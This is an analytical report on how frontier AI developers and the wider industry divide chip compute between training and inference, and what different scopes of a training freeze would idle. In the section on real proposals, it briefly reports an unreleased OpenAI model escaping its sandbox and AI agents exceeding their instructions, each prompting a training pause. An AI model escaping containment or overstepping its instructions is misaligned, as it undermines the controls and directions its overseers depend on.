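# Training and inference shares of AI compute demand, and what a training freeze would mean for the chip industry

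## What counts as training, as inference and as a training freeze?

AI companies use their chips for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Inference is running a model to produce output, such as an answer or a page of code. Engineers call inference "serving" when the output goes to users and customers. Training and serving run largely on the same types of processor, often in the same buildings.

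The split between training and inference matters for policy because some researchers, legislators and company heads want to halt or limit the training of the most capable models. A training freeze, meaning a binding halt on frontier training that leaves existing models in service, would take work away from some chips and leave others as busy as before. Estimating how many chips are in each group requires definitions of training and inference, and neither term is as clear-cut as it sounds.

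### One model, from first experiment to release

Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train many small models, varying the mix of data or the design of the network, to learn which ideas still help at larger sizes. The chips are training during these experiments, but in short bursts, with gaps while someone debugs a failed job. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) also count two other activities at this stage: training models that the company never releases, and generating synthetic data, which one model produces for another to learn from. R&D compute covers all of this plus the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu find that the final run accounts for less than half of R&D compute spending.

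The final run begins with pretraining. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The chips compare the predictions with the real text, work backward through the network to calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and then adjust all the parameters at once. Thousands of chips must exchange results before the next batch, so they need very fast links to one another. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, compared with two for running the model forward. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations, which US legislators have proposed as a legal threshold.

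Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Part of it repeats the arithmetic of pretraining on a small set of worked examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks (the attempts are called rollouts), a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models took about 100 times more computing in pretraining than in post-training until around September 2024, when researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning improve models effectively at larger scale. In its illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

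Before release, the developer evaluates the model's abilities and safety. Then it copies the finished parameters onto many groups of chips, each of which answers requests. From this point the parameters stay fixed, however many people use the model.

### Where the line blurs

Rollouts are hard to classify. They are part of the training run, but while the model writes its attempts, no parameters change and the chips do the same work as when they serve a paying customer. Denain and Wu therefore call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy." However, no user reads the output, which is used only to make the next adjustment to the parameters.

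Synthetic data raises a different difficulty, because the computing may belong to another model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's "training compute" should include the compute used to train a large model that writes its textbook, but leaves the question open. The two models can also belong to different companies. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Anthropic's chips were serving requests, and the same computing generated training data for MiniMax.

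Evaluations are inference too, and their purpose can depend on when they are run. A test before release is part of development, but the same test repeated each month on a model already in service is closer to maintenance. Most supporters of a freeze would presumably want the monthly tests to continue.

The newest case is AI agents that do research inside a lab. The largest labs increasingly use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. An agent repairing a training script puts the same load on a chip as one repairing a customer's billing page, so only the lab knows which task the chip is running.

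One can sort these cases by what the chip is doing or by what the work is for. Sorting by purpose is better for studying a freeze, because a ban on development would end the rollouts and the lab agents' research but leave customers' requests alone. On that basis, all four kinds of work count as R&D compute when a developer does them to build a model. However, purpose is much harder to observe than activity. A claim such as "most AI computing is now inference" can be true of what chips are doing even if most computing doesn't serve users. For example, a lab that shifts its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning raises its inference share even if it gains no customers.

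### Five units, and why they disagree

Analysts measure a "share" of compute in dollars, operations performed, H100-equivalents, gigawatts or chips shipped. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center processor, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. Gigawatts measure the electrical power that chips and their cooling draw. Chips shipped are counted per year, while the installed base is all AI chips in operation.

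To get from operations to dollars, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak that a job achieves. It is low for both training and inference, and lower for inference. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. At their peak figure of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilization of 25% and a price of $2 per chip-hour, near the middle of their range, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The cost of reinforcement learning is far less certain, because they give its utilization as 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the same hourly price, 10^25 operations would cost $28 million at 20% utilization and about $560 million at 1%.

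A dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on pretraining. So does a dollar spent on experiments, which waste more chip time than final runs do. Dollar figures also depend on how many years the cost of a purchased chip is spread over. For OpenAI's 2024 research spending, Epoch AI started from $1 billion of yearly amortization, assumed that chips lose their value over two years, and so counted $2 billion of hardware. If it had assumed four years, it would have counted $4 billion.

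Training's share of compute can vary widely with the unit used to measure it. Suppose a company serves users on 100,000 H100s and trains on 40,000 newer chips, all delivered this year. Each newer chip has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, draws 1.5 times the power and costs twice as much per hour. Training achieves 30% of peak speed and serving achieves 10%.

| Unit | Training's share |
|---|---|
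| Chips in operation | 29% |
| Gigawatts | 38% |
| Dollars, at hourly prices | 44% |
| H100-equivalents | 50% |
| Operations performed | 75% |
| Chips shipped this year | 100% |

Every row is correct. A power company would care about the 38%, and a chip designer worried about next year's orders might look first at the last row. The natural measure of a freeze's effect on existing hardware is the idled share, which is the fraction of the installed base, in H100-equivalents, now doing work that the freeze would forbid.

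### Who supplies the chips

Many companies are involved before an AI chip can train or run a model. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor, and a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes it. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that a packaging plant mounts beside the processor. Server builders assemble the packaged chips into racks. The usual buyer is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta. Hyperscalers use part of the capacity themselves and rent part of it to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has several of these roles, since it designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models.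 Utilities and power-plant developers supply the electricity. Payments go in the opposite direction, from developers back to suppliers, so if developers need fewer chips, foundries and memory makers eventually get fewer orders.

### Three scopes of freeze

A training freeze could affect that chain in very different ways, depending on how it is defined. Three versions cover most of the range, and all of them leave existing models in service.

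- Scope A: no final training runs above a set size. Experiments, synthetic data, smaller runs and lab agents continue.
- Scope B: no frontier R&D compute at all. Frontier developers may serve the models they have, but may not experiment, generate training data or adjust parameters in order to build new ones.
- Scope C: no training of any large AI model by anyone. This extends the prohibition in scope B from frontier developers to every other company, university and government that trains large models.

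Scope A is the easiest to write into law, because a developer can calculate a run's operations in advance, but it also leaves the most room for AI progress to continue. At the prices used above, the $200 million pretraining run in Epoch AI's illustration would use a little under 10^26 operations. The $20 million run that matches its performance, including post-training, would use a little under 10^25, so better methods would have allowed the same performance under a threshold ten times lower. Scope B closes that gap but needs inspectors who can tell a research agent from a customer's agent. Under scope C, they would have to inspect far more than a handful of companies.

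### Where real proposals fall

The best-known early proposal is an open letter from March 2023, signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). They asked all labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reproduces the passage. The proposal falls under scope A, but its threshold is hard to apply because nobody knows for certain how powerful a model will be before training it. The letter had no legal force, and OpenAI went on to train GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

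OpenAI has twice paused training by choice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company suspended frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and promised to resume only with additional safeguards. Both pauses resemble scope A, applied by one company to itself.

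The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is harder to classify because it combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause covers work on "advanced" systems, those trained on 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. The threshold is low, at about $22 million of pretraining by the arithmetic above. Another US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which would cost roughly ten times as much. If regulators took "work on" such systems to include the experiments that lead up to them,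 the pause would move from scope A toward scope B, and in the United States it would bind any developer above the threshold, not only the frontier ones.

The permanent ban may cover more than training. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes text that bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Because the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research, the article, an opinion piece hostile to the bill, concludes that existing frontier models would become illegal. That is a plausible reading of the quoted text, though a regulator might not adopt it. Sanders and Casar's outline of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, tasked the new agency with supervising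 the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some models could return to service after changes. The outline also defined superintelligence more broadly, as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the introduced bill as covering systems that exceed it. The Associated Press report described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

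The difference is very large for the chip industry, because a law that withdrew existing models would idle serving chips as well as training chips. None of the three scopes describes such a law. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. A ban that narrow would mainly affect research agents inside labs, whose work is a type of inference.

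Scope C needs a treaty to bind anyone outside one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. A bill that Sanders (2026) brought to the U.S. Senate in March would instead stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. Labs could keep training in existing data centers, but suppliers would lose the orders for new ones.

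The mildest proposal came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, on November 30, 2026. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of setting no limits.

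Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits could be based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and does not count chips. A score of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A developer can lower a model's score with better methods on the same hardware, and a developer that has reached the limit can keep its chips busy with experiments, safety work or customers. The limits would idle no compute unless the labs agreed on a threshold and one of them reached it.

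## How do AI developers divide their own compute?

The number of chips a freeze would idle at a company depends on how it divides its compute between building models and serving them. Few developers publish this split. Outsiders learn about it from documents that companies showed to investors, from journalists who obtained some of those documents, and, since January 2026, from the filings companies make before selling shares to the public.

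These sources measure spending rather than chip use. If a company rents its computing by the hour and every chip-hour costs about the same, then a company that spends 70% of its compute budget on R&D uses about 70% of its rented capacity for R&D, however efficiently the chips run. Spending shares are therefore a fair estimate of the share of rented capacity that would be idled by a scope B freeze, which would forbid all frontier R&D compute.

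### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and a further sum on research compute, which Epoch AI estimated at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two as R&D. R&D then accounts for $5 billion, or 74%, of a total of about $6.8 billion.

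The journalists' figures came from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a projection. Epoch AI compared the figures with OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion. OpenAI was losing heavily, which is consistent with a compute bill of roughly $6 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would also leave a plausible margin of about 50% on serving. This is weak support, since a compute bill of $8 billion would also have produced a large loss.

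Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, but there is less evidence about how OpenAI divided its share. It may have split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, which would be a large change from 2024. The best available test of this is OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes the main figures: revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with about half of the costs paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

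Those totals do not separate training from serving, but they do show how much serving would have cost if the split were even. If the roughly $17 billion that went to Microsoft paid only for computing, and OpenAI bought none elsewhere, half would be $8.5 billion for serving, or 65 cents for each dollar of revenue. The true compute bill may have been higher. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year. Tripling the 2024 total gives about $21 billion, half of which would be 80 cents per dollar of revenue.

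In 2024 the equivalent figure was 49 cents, so an even split in 2025 would mean that serving had become more expensive relative to revenue. That could have happened if free use grew faster than paid use, or if newer models used more compute per answer. If serving had stayed at 49 cents, it would have taken only 30% to 38% of the compute. The accounts therefore don't show whether the split was even or still favored R&D.

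### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, an R&D share of 60%. The Information reported the $4.1 billion as Anthropic's spending on training its models, and Epoch AI assumed it covered all R&D compute. If it left out some experiments, the true R&D share was higher.

Epoch AI inferred the second number from Anthropic's gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. The Information reported a margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, so direct costs were the other 60%:

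$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

This estimate treats all direct costs as inference compute. Companies usually include other items in direct costs, such as payment processing and customer support, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. An error of ten percentage points in the margin would change the estimate by $450 million. The revenue figure came from Anthropic's "optimistic" projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative.

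Anthropic has since published accounts that allow a check on the total. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on them, gives compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. It gives revenue of $2.545 billion for those months and $4.585 billion for the full year, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts fourth-quarter revenue at 0.69 times compute costs. That implies compute costs of about $3 billion for the quarter and $7.3 billion for the year.

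Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion was therefore about 7% too low, which is close for an estimate based on leaks. The missing half-billion dollars could have gone to serving, R&D or both. R&D's share of the actual total was between 56%, if the missing money all went to serving, and 63%, if it all went to R&D.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents break down compute costs by purpose. Based on these documents, Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of 2025. R&D therefore made up 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's.

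Published accounts are better evidence than leaked projections, but they also have some problems. Denain and Wu give $141 million for MiniMax's R&D compute over the twelve months to September 2025, which is hard to reconcile with $142 million in the last nine of those months. If MiniMax spent the $141 million evenly over the year, its R&D share for the nine months was about 74%. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only fees paid to outside computing providers, so its true R&D share may be even higher than 95% if it also did research on its own machines.

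A developer of open-weight models can have a low inference share even if many people use its models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own chips at their own expense. This makes Z.ai a poor guide to a company like Anthropic, which keeps its models' parameters private and sells access. The two Chinese companies are also much smaller. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as MiniMax did in the year that Denain and Wu examined.

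### How much of R&D is the final run?

A scope A freeze would forbid only final training runs above a set size, so its effect depends on the share of R&D compute those runs use. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

To get these figures, the researchers took each company's R&D compute bill for a year and listed the models it released over a similar period. That period started one quarter later because a company pays for training before it releases the model. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the researchers estimated how many operations went into each model, including post-training, and converted them to dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as utilization and the price of a chip-hour.

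One model, GPT-4.5, probably made up most of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware for that run than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give about $390 million. The top of all three ranges, an unlikely combination, gives $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year.

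MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model that accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending. Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the experiments that led to them in the R&D total.

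The rest of the R&D money went to basic research, experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu calculate this remainder by subtraction, so they cannot say how much went to each. They expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on it, because followers can learn from the leaders' publications and the behavior of their models. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide error ranges, so I think it is weak evidence either way.

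Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If OpenAI's final runs achieved twice the utilization of its other R&D, the 9.6% of spending that went to them would have bought about 18% of the operations. But the spending share is the better guide to the share of chips a training freeze would idle, because a chip reserved for an experiment is occupied even when it isn't computing.

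A scope A freeze would have forbidden about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, plus any large runs for models that OpenAI never released. A scope B freeze would have forbidden 74%. Under a scope A freeze, OpenAI could have moved the affected chips to experiments instead of leaving them idle. The final run's share may have risen since 2024 as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning, which is part of the final run. That share would have to rise several times over for the two freezes to forbid similar shares of spending.

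### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares in the United States. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. This was the company's largest operating expense, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and $5.6 billion of it came in the second quarter.

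The October version did not include full accounts for the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that 26 days was too short to prepare them to the required standard. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic added them on November 2, in an amendment that also disclosed more than $895 billion in future spending commitments. Sacra puts the third-quarter compute expense at $9.863 billion, more than in the whole first half. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's figures.

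Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, discusses an 85% margin. If that is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, then serving took 15% of the $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the first-half compute bill. This is consistent with Downing's figure, but both articles discuss the same prospectus, so it isn't independent confirmation.

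This split is too coarse to show exactly what a freeze would stop. "Most" and "less than a third" may not add up to the total, and the remainder could include free users or the staff's own use of Claude. The split also doesn't show how much of the R&D was final runs, rollouts or agents writing research code. A scope A freeze would stop only the final runs, and there is no figure for those at Anthropic.

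The split is even harder to estimate for the third quarter, when revenue was 1.72 times compute expense, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the expense includes computing that doesn't serve customers. We therefore can't work out the third-quarter split from it.

Anthropic attributed the quarter's lower profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Those prices also make spending a less reliable measure of how many chips it used. If the short-term chips cost 50% more per hour than the others, they would account for 51% of the bill but only 41% of the capacity. Anthropic's spending shares could then misstate the share of its chips that a training freeze would idle, depending on whether it used the short-term chips mainly for customers or for research.

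Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Serving is only part of compute, so it cost at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the later quarter. The 40% gross margin for 2025 implied a serving cost of up to 60 cents. If that margin was accurate, serving became cheaper relative to revenue, even on the unrealistic assumption that Anthropic did no R&D in the spring of 2026.

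Inference was about 40% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and under a third in early 2026. Anthropic may have shifted toward R&D, but the first figure comes from a leaked margin and the second from a prospectus, and the two may count different things as inference.

### Accounting traps

Several accounting choices can change these shares without moving a single chip from one job to another.

In 2024 Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and sold access to them through its Azure cloud. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's $1.8 billion in inference spending excludes this computing, which it thinks was significant but possibly smaller than OpenAI's own. If it cost Microsoft $1 billion, R&D's share of all computing on OpenAI's models that year was 64% rather than 74%. A training freeze would not change how much Microsoft used those chips.

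Sales through partners can distort revenue as well. Anthropic counts the full price a customer pays through Amazon, Microsoft or Google as its own revenue and records the partner's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer pays $100, the partner keeps $25 and serving costs $30, Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 70%. A company that counted only the $75 it received would report 60%. Both margins are correct, but an analyst who applied the 60% margin to the $100 of revenue would estimate serving costs at $40, a third too high.

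Free users are a larger problem because they bring in no subscription revenue, so a company may count the cost of serving them as marketing and leave it out of the gross margin. For example, if a developer spent $7 billion on R&D compute, $4 billion on serving paying customers and $3 billion on serving free users, R&D would account for half of the total. An analyst working from the gross margin would find only the $4 billion and, if she assigned the rest to R&D, would put the R&D share at 71%. This matters most for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, by Sacra's figures. The totals reported from its 2025 accounts do not show where it records the cost of free use.

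Developers also spread some costs over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period for OpenAI's research compute; R&D's share of 2024 compute would be 69% with a one-year period and 80% with a four-year period. Anthropic's first-half figures are less affected, because the company rented nearly all its computing and spent only $482 million on capital equipment, according to Tully. It has since begun to buy chips for data centers that partners will run for it. The cost of those chips will enter its accounts gradually, so its future compute expense will reflect the capacity in use less directly.

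R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D expense for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, which is more than the company's entire compute bill. That expense must therefore include other costs, such as researchers' pay, so dividing it by total expenses would not give the share of compute that went to R&D.

The table gives shares of compute spending and omits Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of all three companies' computing capacity, which is not directly comparable with spending.

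| Developer | Period | R&D share | Inference share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 26% | Medium: leaked investor documents, partly projections; omits Microsoft's serving |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Not established; half is possible | Not established; half is possible | Low: audited totals, but no reported split |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | About 40% | Medium: leaked projections; total within 7% of later accounts |
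| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | More than half | Less than a third | Medium: press reports of the prospectus; treatment of free users unclear |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | Not established | Not established | High for the total, but no split |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 74% to 79% | 21% to 26% | Fairly high: listing documents, with one inconsistency in the R&D figure |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Fairly high for its own spending; omits research on its own machines |

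## How much of the world's AI compute goes to training?

A training freeze could idle most of a frontier developer's chips and still leave most of the world's AI chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

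### How Epoch AI made the estimate

The estimate of the world total is based on chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and news reports to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips weren't running yet because new servers have to be shipped, stored and installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if the average delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

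Epoch AI had to use different evidence for each developer. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converted this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling as OpenAI grew. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical hourly prices, and got 1.64 million.

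Epoch AI based its figure for Anthropic on a guess by a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks about half of this powered Trainium2, an Amazon chip that performs fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's newer chips, and so estimates 1.19 million.

Google is harder, because its AI lab shares chips with the rest of the company. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running. According to Google's finance chief, about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

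DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

DeepMind's compute = 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million

Only the 50% figure comes from Google. Epoch AI thinks the 46% figure could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds, and it guesses that Meta's lab had about half of Meta's running chips. The SpaceXAI figure is more certain because SpaceX has published details of the two large data centers that hold most of its chips.

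Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these results for December 2025. The last column divides each median by 16 million.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
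| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

The five developers still used slightly less than half of the world total if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running. The same medians would add up to 51% of that total, but a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. With Epoch AI's figures for a two-quarter delay, the five developers' total drops to about 5.6 million, or 47%.

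### What the other chips do

Most of the remaining chips probably belong to the five big US hyperscalers, which own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. They use some of it for their older businesses and rent much of the rest to customers.

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see, are probably among the largest of these uses. If Meta's lab had half of the company's running chips, recommendation and other core business had the other half, about 830,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than SpaceXAI had in total. Meta's recommenders are large transformers, the type of network behind language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, and Google also runs AI for search, maps, translation and self-driving cars. This kind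 of work is still growing. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, finance chief Colette Kress listed search, advertising and recommendation among the hyperscale workloads still moving from ordinary processors to AI chips.

Cloud customers are harder to count. Nvidia earned $75 billion from data centers in the quarter it reported that May, of which $38 billion came from hyperscalers and $37 billion from specialist AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. The $37 billion includes some sales for frontier use, because specialist clouds such as CoreWeave rent capacity to OpenAI.

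Some of the remaining compute runs frontier models but isn't counted in the frontier developers' totals. Epoch AI estimates that the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models equals at most roughly 25% of OpenAI's own compute, or about 430,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and makers of image, audio, biology and robotics models as other likely users of AI compute, but doesn't estimate how much each one uses. Some of them train heavily. MiniMax and Z.ai, for instance, spent most of their compute budgets on R&D. Training outside the five big developers could therefore be substantial, and its size is the largest unknown for outsiders estimating the worldwide split between training and inference.

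### A range for frontier training

The estimates so far allow a rough calculation, with three inputs, of how much of the world's AI compute goes to frontier R&D and how much of that goes to final training runs.

Frontier developers have about 35% to 45% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20% to 30%, depending on the delay before chips are installed, and the labs inside Google and Meta at roughly 15%.

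About 50% to 60% of that compute is used for R&D. According to Epoch AI's figures, the share was about half at OpenAI in 2025 and about 60% at Anthropic.

Final training runs take about 10% to 23% of R&D compute, the range that Denain and Wu found across OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

Multiplying the low values together, and then the high ones, gives:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier R&D | 0.35 × 0.50 = 18% | 0.45 × 0.60 = 27% |
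| Final training runs | 0.175 × 0.10 = 2% | 0.27 × 0.23 = 6% |

With 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, frontier R&D would have occupied 2.8 to 4.3 million of them, and final runs 0.3 to 1 million. These numbers are calculated from estimates for the end of 2025, not measured directly, and the true values could lie outside the ranges.

The R&D share is the weakest input for a scope B freeze. It comes from two companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which together had 52% of the five developers' compute, don't publish how they divide it. Frontier R&D would take about 16% of the world total if those three used 30% of their compute for R&D, and about 25% if they used 75%.

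Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, a category that mostly covers shared AI research. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D, or about 63% of its estimated total. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate for DeepMind training, roughly 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud division, because the two shares together would leave very little for DeepMind's consumer products and everything else Google does with AI.

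The share going to final runs may have risen since 2024 as reinforcement learning has grown. If so, the 6% upper limit is too low.

The calculation also treats shares of spending as shares of computing power. If developers give their newest and most cost-effective chips to researchers, R&D's share of H100-equivalents is larger than its share of spending. The five developers also aren't the only companies building frontier models. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon use for theirs, and says it could be a lot.

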